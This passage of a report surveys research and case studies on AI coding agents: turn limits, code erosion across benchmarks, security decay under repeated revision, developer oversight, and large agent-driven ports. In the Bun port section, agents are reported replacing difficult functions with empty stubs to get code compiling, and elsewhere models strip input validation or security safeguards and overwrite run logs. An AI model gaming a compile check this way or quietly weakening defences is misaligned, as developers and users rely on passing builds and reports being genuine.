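2. For each run, record the number of turns, the running cost after each turn, and whether a verifier outside the agent's control passed the result.
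3. For several possible limits, count how many successful runs finished in time and add up what all the runs would have cost.
4. Work out the price of each additional solution and compare it with the cost of having a person, a stronger model or a fresh attempt do the task.
5. Try the chosen limit on new tasks, with reminders on and with the files kept at the cut-off.

Suppose a team has 200 logged runs, of which 140 succeeded, and the replay gives these results:

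| Turn limit | Solved | Total cost | Price of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96 | $130 | – |
| 60 | 126 | $190 | $2.00 |
| 80 | 136 | $235 | $4.50 |
| 120 | 139 | $290 | $18.33 |
| 250 | 140 | $360 | $70.00 |

The limit should be 120 turns if an unsolved task costs the team $40 of a developer's time, and 80 if it costs $10. The last two rows are based on four solutions in total, so the team should treat those prices as rough and collect more long runs if the choice matters. Li and colleagues' formula would give a budget of 75 turns here, because 90% of the successes finished within 60. Turn 75 is a sensible point to check whether the agent is stuck, but ending every run there would lose some solutions that cost only a few dollars each.

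The replay counts a run as lost if it had not finished by the limit. With reminders and saved files, some of those runs should still succeed, so the true losses are probably smaller. The last step therefore needs live runs, and a team that can afford it should also save the code after each turn and test it later, as Cim and colleagues did.

The team should repeat the measurement when it changes the model, the harness or the kind of task. Until then, it can watch the share of runs that hit the limit. If that share suddenly rises, the limit may be cutting off good work or the agent may be getting stuck more often, and reading a few of the stopped runs should show which.

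## Does repeated editing make code harder to maintain, and does a plan prevent it?

Solve rates, stopping rules and turn limits all treat a task as finished once the code passes its tests. But someone usually has to change that code later, and code that passes every test can still be hard to change.

An agent may edit the same code many times to revise it until it meets the same requirements, as in a retry loop on a single bug, or to extend it as new requirements are added. Most experiments on code quality test extending, so they are better evidence about a program that an agent builds up over weeks than about an agent that needs four tries to fix one bug.

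### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder. Each later checkpoint is a new session in which the agent gets a new requirement and the code from the previous session, but no other record of earlier sessions.

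In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to search only Python files. The agent must then add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only what the program must do, and the agent never sees the tests, so it must make every decision about the program's structure itself.

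The strict solve rate is the share of checkpoints where the code passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests, and the core rate counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

None of the 15 models got through all the checkpoints of any problem. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict rate, 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). Its core rate was 66.8%, so it usually built the main feature but then failed on details or broke something older. Across all models, the last checkpoint cost more than twice as much as the first.

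### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Agents often add a feature by inserting another branch into a function that already has many. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity has collected in such functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions it makes. Each function *f* has a mass:

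mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = (mass of the functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose the expense export has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `export_expenses` | 16 | 100 | 16 × 10 = 160 |
| `apply_filters` | 5 | 36 | 5 × 6 = 30 |
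| `format_row` | 2 | 25 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

Only `export_expenses` is above the threshold, so the erosion is 160/200, or 0.80. Splitting it into two functions with complexities of 8 and 9 would reduce the erosion to 0, although the program would still make the same decisions. In a small program, the score can jump when a single function crosses the threshold.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

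verbosity = (lines that match a rule for wasteful code or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

The 137 rules cover habits such as creating a variable and using it only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.40.

### How the code changed

Erosion rose from the first checkpoint to the last in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced it with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options had its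 own pair of nearly identical branches.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion, 2.0 times the projects' average of 0.34, and 0.44 for verbosity, 2.3 times their average of 0.19. Human code also deteriorates, but less often. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects with enough history to measure.

Erosion also grew about five times as much per checkpoint in the agents' programs as between sampled commits in the projects. The two intervals are not equivalent, because a checkpoint always adds a feature, while the time between two sampled commits could include anything from one small fix to months of work.

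Erosion also varied widely between models. It fell with successive OpenAI models, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.64 for GPT 5.3 Codex, 0.51 for GPT 5.4 and 0.49 for GPT 5.5. The GPT 5.5 figure is still about 1.4 times the human average. Over three versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.7, erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76. The published results stop at GPT 5.5, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models that may behave differently.

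### What the plan-first prompt changed

The main runs used a "just-solve" prompt, which told the agent to satisfy the specification and keep a list of the packages it needed. For three models, Orlanski and colleagues also tried a plan-first prompt and an "anti-slop" prompt, which warned against bad coding habits but didn't mention planning.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint |
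|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Just-solve | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 23.5% | 57.1% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 21.4% | 62.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Just-solve | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 25.5% | 61.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 25.0% | 63.3% | $0.83 |
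| GPT 5.5 | Just-solve | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 24.0% | 63.3% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 24.0% | 67.3% | $1.61 |

The plan-first prompt lowered erosion and verbosity for all three models, but their strict solve rates also fell. GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.29, below the average for the human projects, while its strict solve rate fell from 14.8% to 8.2%, a loss of 13 checkpoints. The core rate rose slightly for all three models, so the agents still built the main features but got more of the details wrong.

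The prompt may explain some of those errors. It warns against "extra defensive checks", but the hidden tests include bad input and other failures that a program needs checks to handle. The prompt also has the agent refactor working code, which can break it. Orlanski and colleagues tested neither explanation. They also list only one run for each model and prompt, so part of the drop could be luck.

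Neither prompt reliably stopped the decline. The code started out tidier but then deteriorated about as fast as before, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that was better at the end than at the start.

This experiment is weak evidence about planning, because only one line of the plan-first prompt concerns it: "Before coding plan out what you need to implement." The next steps are to write a simple solution, check it and refactor it. The prompt then lists eight habits to avoid, and the anti-slop prompt lists the same eight. With every model, the anti-slop prompt reduced erosion even more than the plan-first prompt did, so the style advice could account for the whole improvement.

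The prompt also leaves out most of what developers expect from a plan. It doesn't require research into the existing code, and no person reviewed the result. The agent didn't have to save its plan to a file, so the next session might never see it. For the code-search tool, a reviewer who knew that more languages were coming could have told the agent at the first checkpoint to keep the Python logic separate. That information wasn't in the specification, so more careful planning wouldn't have revealed it.

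### Does messy code make the next feature harder?

For agents, erosion was a poor predictor of the next checkpoint's pass rate (correlation −0.02) and cost (0.17). The number of lines in the program predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). Changing the complexity threshold or the weight given to a function's size made little difference.

So an agent seems able to work around a 240-line function over a handful of checkpoints. A person may have much more trouble reading it, but Orlanski and colleagues did not measure human effort.

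SlopCodeBench also cannot separate the effect of an agent's earlier code from the difficulty of the later features, because no agent attempted a late checkpoint with clean code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Its benchmark, previously called EvoClaw, contains 98 development goals, or milestones, from the histories of seven open-source projects. In one setting, the agent works through a project's milestones in order and builds on its own code. In the other, it starts each milestone with the code the project's developers had written by that point.

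Agents scored over 80% when they started from the developers' code. When they built on their own earlier code, the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Newer models have since overtaken these, which date from late 2025 and early 2026, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

The score needs some care. It combines recall, the share of the new feature's tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision:

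precision = (newly passing tests + 1) / (newly passing tests + newly broken tests + 1)

The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On average, a milestone has about 17 tests for the new feature and 6,218 for existing behaviour. An agent that passes all 17 but breaks 100 of the others has preserved more than 98% of the existing behaviour, yet its precision is 18/118, or 0.15, and its score is 0.26. One mistake in a widely used file can break that many tests, and they keep failing at later milestones until the agent fixes it. The fall from 80% to 38% therefore exaggerates how much of the software stopped working.

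Agents could still add features as the projects went on, but they kept breaking old ones. Failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the problems at later ones, and agents rarely completed later milestones in full. Deng and colleagues traced about 57% of the failures in Claude Opus 4.6's runs to logic errors, in which the agent changed the right part of the code incorrectly. Unrepaired bugs are therefore a more likely reason for the low scores than poor code structure. This would fit with erosion's weak correlations in SlopCodeBench.

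In the middle of a project, agents that continued their own work typically needed about 17% fewer turns per milestone than agents that started fresh, because they already knew the code. They lost this advantage later, when they had to spend more turns on debugging.

Extra attempts didn't make up for the accumulated errors. The OpenHands harness allowed up to 3,000 iterations per milestone and restarted sessions automatically. GPT 5.3-Codex ran there for an average of 18.75 hours per project and scored 26.5%, compared with 8.2 hours and 28.9% in OpenAI's own harness. The agents that scored lowest repeatedly edited the same files without running tests. Agents that tested moderately scored highest, although this is only a correlation.

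Every agent in SWE-Milestone had a specification for each milestone, averaging 1,348 words. Expert reviewers had checked that the specifications were clear and gave enough information to do the work. So a good description of the next feature doesn't by itself protect the earlier ones. A plan for extending a program should also name the existing behaviour that must not change, and if the agent breaks a test, it should fix the code before moving on. SWE-Milestone graded a copy of the code while the agent kept working, so an agent learned that it had broken something only if it ran the tests itself.

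### Many rounds towards one goal

In the benchmark SWE-CI, agents do learn about failing tests after every round. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, an average of 233 days and 71 commits apart, and had agents update the older version until it passed the newer version's tests. The study used 100 such tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), which reuses the benchmark's data, describes a later release with 226.

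Each round starts with a planning step, in which an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and the code, then writes at most five urgent requirements. A "programmer" agent implements them, and the harness runs the tests again. The loop ends when all the tests pass or after 20 rounds. Because the final goal never changes, this is closer than SlopCodeBench to a retry loop on one very large task.

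Regressions, which are changes that break a test that used to pass, were common even with planning in each round. Most of the 20 models avoided them on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so on more than half. The measure is strict, since a test that breaks in one round and passes again in the next still counts as a regression. The study did not test the models without the architect, so the planning step may have prevented some regressions.

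Most of the progress came in the first four rounds. Stronger models tended to finish early, while weaker ones used all 20 rounds without finishing. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models, and for 11 models each regression affected fewer tests as the rounds went on.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful solutions with the developers' own code. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. But all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index, which combines measures of size and complexity into one score.

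The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people invest more in organising their code. That may be partly right, but the developers had also done months of other work that the tests didn't cover, which would make their changes longer anyway.

### Revising code that already works

A loop that only asks a model to improve the code can go on indefinitely because, unlike a retry loop that ends when a test passes, it has no set stopping point. Each additional round could damage the code.

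In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed a security review. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rewrite each one ten times in a row without human intervention, using prompts that asked for more speed, more features, better security or just "improvement". The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each in the first round and 6.2 in the last three.

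| What the prompts asked for | Vulnerabilities found over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Better performance | 124 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 |
| Better security | 38 |

Even when asked to improve security, the model introduced vulnerabilities, often by replacing a standard cryptographic library with its own code or using the library incorrectly. In another case, the model received only vague requests to improve a database function, and by the second round it had removed the safeguard that stops user input from running as a database command.

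Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds before a person reviews the code. Frequent review is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that the limit should be exactly three. Rounds 1 to 3 differed clearly from rounds 8 to 10, but neighbouring rounds did not differ significantly.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models on 24 small Python and Java programs and checked the results with Semgrep, which scans code for known vulnerability patterns. After ten rounds, 10.5% of runs with GPT-5-Nano ended with a higher number of serious vulnerabilities than they started with, compared with 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The average number of serious vulnerabilities rose slightly for GPT-5-Nano and fell slightly for the other two, so some programs got safer while others got worse. These results are much milder than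 the one for GPT-4o, although the two studies count vulnerabilities differently.

Scanners miss some damage. When a user asked for simpler code, a model deleted a function that validated input, and the scanner reported nothing because the remaining code matched no known vulnerability. Chen, Bian and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 look for weakened defences as well. With GPT-5-Nano, these hidden problems increased in 12.5% of unprotected runs and in 20.8% of runs where the harness rejected any edit that failed the scan.

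They suggest that a clean scan encourages the model to make riskier changes. Their other results don't fit this explanation well, because hidden problems increased in only 12.5% of runs when the harness required both a clean scan and passing tests. If each method had 96 runs, as each model did in the main comparison, the rise to 20.8% could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a clean scan doesn't rule out hidden damage.

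The paper's defence works much like the constraints in a task-specific plan. In each round, an agent lists the parts of the program that keep it secure, such as permission checks, and the harness rejects edits that remove them. The harness also runs the tests and the scanner, limits the size of each change and passes on lessons from rejected edits. With all these measures, hidden problems increased in only 2.1% of runs, but the agent completed only 77% of the requested changes.

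Chen, Bian and colleagues also gave the model the list without rejecting any edits, and the share of runs that ended with more serious vulnerabilities fell from 11.5% to 2.5%. Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that telling an agent what to preserve in a particular program can reduce the damage from repeated edits. However, the programs were single files averaging 124 lines, and GPT-5-Nano is a small model, so the effect may differ in a large codebase.

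Some repeated revision stabilizes on its own. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java snippets for readability five times in a row, using three kinds of prompt. The changes tended to converge, although the model sometimes went back and forth between versions. A few edits broke the code in each round, and even a small risk accumulates. If 1% of edits broke a snippet, about 5% of snippets would break over five rounds. Once the code has stopped changing much, further rounds carry that risk with little benefit.

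### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Project maintainers look at more than complexity scores when they decide whether to accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on that decision. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created the benchmark and released a harder version in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

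The agent gets an informal request and is graded partly on requirements it has to infer from the code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the maintainers' criteria in the previous version covered correct behaviour, no damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and respect for the project's conventions. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted total, so an average score of 45% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45% of the changes.

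When Claude Opus 5.5 was released, it had the highest score on FrontierCode 2.0, at 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These models are much newer than those in SlopCodeBench, but their changes still often don't meet maintainers' standards.

Each FrontierCode task is a single change to an existing project, so these shortcomings appear before any repeated editing. If nobody corrects them, the next agent has to build on them. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harder that makes the next change. Some of its criteria do concern faults that a research step could catch. In one example, the request describes a bug in one part of the code, and a thorough agent should notice the same bug in a related part. An agent that reads both parts before editing has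 a better chance of fixing both, though Cognition did not compare agents with and without a plan.

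## What do developers do in practice, and how has it turned out?

Developers at work tend to stay involved throughout a task, whereas in benchmarks the agent usually works alone from the request to the finished change. Many developers plan first and then iterate in small steps.

### How experienced developers divide the work

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks they chose, and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience. Eleven of the 13 worked on new features, and all of them kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan for the agent to polish.

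Two of the plans had 70 and 71 steps, but the developers using them never had the agent carry out more than six at once. Across the 13 developers, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. In one prompt, a developer listed the steps for a feature that lets users score annotations from 1 to 4, then told the agent to do only the first. Developers who work this way plan the whole feature but see a result after every step or two, so they can change the rest of the plan before the agent builds on a mistake.

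"Vibing" means trusting the agent instead of carefully reviewing its code. The title slightly overstates how rare this was. Nine developers, working in their own field, read every change. Three others, working outside their field, let the agent lead the implementation and didn't always read the code, though they watched its decisions and tried out the program.

The survey asked open questions about which tasks suit an agent. Huang and colleagues counted how many respondents mentioned each kind of task:

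| Task | Said agents suit it | Said they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing an implementation plan for one feature | 6 | 3 |
| High-level planning, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Fitting new code into existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Producing finished code in one go | 5 | 23 |

These developers mostly trusted agents to carry out a plan but were divided about letting them make one. No respondent thought agents were suitable for completely autonomous work.

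Some developers also described repeated attempts that failed. One tried about 30 times to get an animated web banner right and never did. The banner had no test suite, so the developer had to check every attempt. A survey respondent who liked using agents for debugging warned that they "can get stuck in debug loops".

Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents from GitHub users active around AI projects, and only 6% of the people they emailed answered, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. The AI models in the study also date from 2025. The researchers found that experienced developers plan and supervise, but they didn't measure whether those who planned more got better software.

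### Plans and tests in place of reading the code

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also drafted plans with their agents and divided the work into pieces they could test separately. One had learned to do this after an agent left to work alone made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a conflicting one in another part.

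Hardly any developers watched the agent once it started. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made watching seem unnecessary. Developers who noticed trouble often did so because a run or conversation was unusually long, which is a weak sign of trouble. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

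Comparisons of token use leave out the work of reviewing each iteration. Whenever developers asked for a fix, they felt they had to review all of the code again, because the agent might have changed something unrelated. This is a reason to agree on more in the plan, or to let the agent repair its work against tests before anyone reads it.

Many of the developers saved time on review by treating the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both assumptions can be wrong at once, as they would have been for the Waypoint implementation that passed its tests but lacked the planned interface changes.

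The developers disagreed about how far to take this. One argued that nobody needs to look at the code at all if people take full responsibility for the tests. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked. Developers also let agents work freely on prototypes but reviewed changes to existing systems much more closely.

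Dhanorkar and colleagues offer little guidance on spending caps. Most of their interviewees had generous token allowances, and cost hardly affected how they supervised their agents.

### Plan files that nobody updates

Developers plan often, but few seem to store their plans with their code. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 GitHub repositories in May 2026 and found 85 plan files in only ten of them. One Salesforce repository held 66 of the files, and a single developer had contributed 67 across two Salesforce repositories.

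These numbers are weak evidence of how many developers plan. The researchers searched only the folders `.claude/plans`, `.cursor/plans` and `.gemini/plans`, so they would have missed plans in general folders such as `docs/` or `specs/`, and plans that stayed on a developer's own computer. In Huang and colleagues' study, only three of the 13 developers saved plans to files at all.

The plans averaged 876 words, and the shortest had 116. The most common purpose was refactoring and moving code to new tools (20 plans), followed by testing and new features (12 each). A section on implementation steps appeared in 54 plans, one on the files or locations to change in 46, and one on testing or validation in 40. More than half of the plans had no separate section on how to check the work, although some may have mentioned tests elsewhere. Only 21 had a section on design decisions or on constraints the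 agent should respect.

Only seven of the 85 files changed after their first commit. This may be harmless for a plan that covers one task, because nobody needs it once the task is done. It becomes a problem if a later agent reads the old plan as a description of the current code. Developers could mark finished plans as finished or delete them. The specifications that Zhang and Xia recommend updating before the code are meant to last much longer, and this search would have found them only if they were in one of the three folders.

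### A planned loop with a person at the end

Planning and looping can be parts of the same routine. Apache Magpie's *spec-loop* is a retry loop in the style of Ralph that the developers of Magpie, an open-source framework, have for building the framework itself. It works from a folder of specifications, with one file for each area of the software:

1. In a planning pass, the agent compares the specifications with the code and rewrites a prioritised list of what is missing. It changes no code. It also leaves out any work that an open pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting review, already covers.
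2. In a build pass, an agent with a fresh context takes the most important remaining item, makes the change on a separate branch, validates it and commits it there.
3. The script prints the commands for uploading the branch and opening a pull request. A person decides whether to run them.

Two more kinds of pass keep the documents usable. An update pass finds features that people have added without a specification and writes the missing specifications. Another pass shortens the work list to around 300 lines when it exceeds about 500, while keeping all the planned items.

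By default, every build pass starts from the main branch, which contains only code that people have accepted. This partly answers the criticism that small misreadings build up in a Ralph loop, because a bad change stays on its own branch until someone reviews it. But a task that depends on another has to wait until the earlier code is merged. For example, the pass that adds the button for the expense export won't find the export function if nobody has merged it yet. The developer can choose a different starting branch, but then the agent is building on unreviewed code again.

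A developer can set a maximum number of passes for the loop, such as ten; otherwise, the number is unlimited. Apache Magpie lists no setting to limit turns or spending within a pass, but a developer can supply a wrapper script for the agent, and that script could set Claude Code's spending cap for each pass.

Some of the supported agents run with their permission checks switched off because nobody is present to answer them. The documentation therefore requires a sandbox and tells developers to remove any credentials that would let the agent upload code. Without them, an agent can't publish its work even if it ignores the instruction not to. The documentation doesn't report how many of the loop's changes people accept or how long review takes.

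### Two ports of existing programs

The largest published successes are ports, in which agents translate a working program into another language. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it to Rust because memory errors kept recurring and Rust's compiler rejects many of them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents took 11 days to produce a version that passed the whole test suite. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

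Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, then had it turn the discussion into a porting guide. Rust's compiler also checks how long each piece of memory stays in use, which Zig leaves to the programmer. So agents examined every field of every data structure in the program and recorded proposed answers for the difficult ones in a second file. Other agents checked both documents for mistakes and contradictions, and Sumner read them too. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

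The remaining work ran in about 50 loops, with up to 64 agents at a time. In a typical loop, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, so they were less likely to accept the writer's assumptions. Agents first translated every file without trying to run anything. They then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, got simple commands to run, and fixed failing tests.

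The plan didn't prevent several false starts. Within about two minutes of starting the full run, agents sharing a folder began undoing each other's work with Git commands. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones, much as Huntley's did. Sumner generally corrected the loop's instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of comments to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

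Sumner mentions no cap on spending, and he monitored the loops himself for most of the 11 days. The run cost about $165,000 at list prices, although cached text made up 92% of the input tokens. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

Bun's existing tests made this much iteration useful. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. Together they made more than a million checks. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test to get the port to pass. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

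Even this suite missed 19 regressions that Sumner's team later found and fixed. In one case, the agent had copied a check that also updated a list of files. Zig always runs the code inside such a check, but Rust removes this kind of check from release builds, so the list stopped updating there. In another, the agent had used a placeholder of 64 for a size that could be 2,048 in the original, and commented that a later phase would supply the proper value. Nobody replaced it, and large projects hit the lower limit.

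But the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6.

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it ported the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agent, from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the port, presents it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) as a rewrite that GitHub couldn't have afforded before agents. The port produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in 14.5 weeks and cost about $120,000 in tokens.

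Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once because a gradual port would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages. GitHub chose a gradual port despite that extra work. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub's engineers connected the new Rust code to the old program and ported it in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while still releasing new versions. Users could therefore expose a mistake in one part before the agents had translated the rest.

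GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software, and that no person read all 800,000 lines. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of the final code each, so reading them all closely would have taken a huge amount of work. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the Rust version ran at least three times as fast.

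In both ports, the old program gave the agents a complete record of how the software should behave, which most plans lack. If a detail was unclear, an agent could read the old code or run it. Having an existing program also removes much of the need to ask what users want. A developer in Huang and colleagues' study had a similar experience on a smaller scale, moving a project to the React library in three days instead of an estimated two weeks. He didn't think anyone had found a bug in it since.

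These cases are evidence that planning and iteration can work together on a very large job when the verifier is strong. They don't show how much the planning contributed, because nobody ran the same port without it. Both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, and a failed port would be less likely to get a long public write-up.

### A specification without an existing program

In early 2026, the software company OrangeLoops built a new mobile app with Spec Kit and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OrangeLoops' *Spec-Driven Development with AI* calls the app Halo, a pseudonym. The team had documentation and its own starter templates, but no earlier version of the app to compare with, which made the result harder to check.

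Spec Kit's workflow produced 94 tasks for the server and 101 for the mobile interface. The agent completed the server tasks in 66 minutes. The recorded time for the interface was about an hour, which is too low because agents overwrote the timing logs for four of the 12 stages. The lost logs are another reason to keep a run's records where the agent can't edit them.

Applying the visual design then took about four hours. Testing, repairs, test data and senior review took four days. One problem was that the app couldn't log in to its own server properly. The agent hadn't carried over the code in OrangeLoops' template that attached the user's login token to each request. Fixing this took several rounds, partly because the app and server were in separate repositories and developers had to pass information between two agent sessions by hand.

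| | Bun | Copilot runtime | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Port from Zig to Rust | Port from TypeScript to Rust | New mobile app |
| Order of work | Whole program at once | 128 pull requests | Server, interface, visual design, then full testing |
| Main checks | Existing test suite and agent reviewers | Automated tests and human review | Testing of the whole app after generation |
| Time | 11 days to pass the tests | 14.5 weeks | About 2 hours of recorded generation, 4 hours of design, 4 days of testing and repair |
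| Model cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | Not reported |

Any new app needs testing and review, so the four days alone don't count against Spec Kit. They show that the time an agent takes to write code is a poor estimate of when the software will be ready. OrangeLoops says the whole project took less than two weeks, compared with six weeks for two developers working conventionally. The six weeks is an internal estimate by a company that sells this kind of work, and the company doesn't separately report the time spent on the specification.

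The order of work probably made the repairs harder. The agent finished both halves before anyone tested them together, so the team discovered problems late, as critics of waterfall development warn. If the team had first built and tested only the login, from the interface to the server, it would probably have noticed the missing token before the agent wrote the other features. OrangeLoops draws a similar lesson about the visual design, which it would now include in the specification from the start.

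### Can other people maintain the code?

Finishing a project quickly is less useful if the next developer struggles to change it. Sumner reports that Bun's new code feels very similar to the old code, because the agents translated it closely instead of redesigning it. People who knew the Zig version can therefore still find their way around. This advantage comes from porting existing code closely, so a new app such as Halo doesn't have it. Sumner was writing less than two months after the merge, and about 4% of the Rust code was still in sections marked as unsafe, where the compiler can't guarantee that memory is used correctly.

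Developers in the interviews were less comfortable with code that an agent had written for them. One who wanted to make a tiny change, such as to a font size, first spent a long time working out the code. A respondent to Huang and colleagues' survey complained that agents often wrote their own versions of functions that already existed in core libraries. These individual experiences don't show how common such problems are or whether a plan would have prevented them.

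Broader field figures often measure something else, such as the time to finish a task or the number of changes accepted. Huang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which experienced open-source maintainers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study in which organisations that used Cursor's agent merged 26% more changes than those that didn't. A team could merge more changes because it was building more features or because it was fixing earlier work.

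Both figures also compare work with and without AI, so they can't separate the effect of planning from that of iterating. Abubakar and colleagues suggest a comparison that would better separate the two. In the Salesforce repository that held most of the plan files, researchers could match changes that had a plan to similar ones that didn't, then compare how long each took to merge and how often developers later reversed it. A change that nobody reverses may still be hard to build on, so researchers would also need to track what happened when someone next edited the same code.
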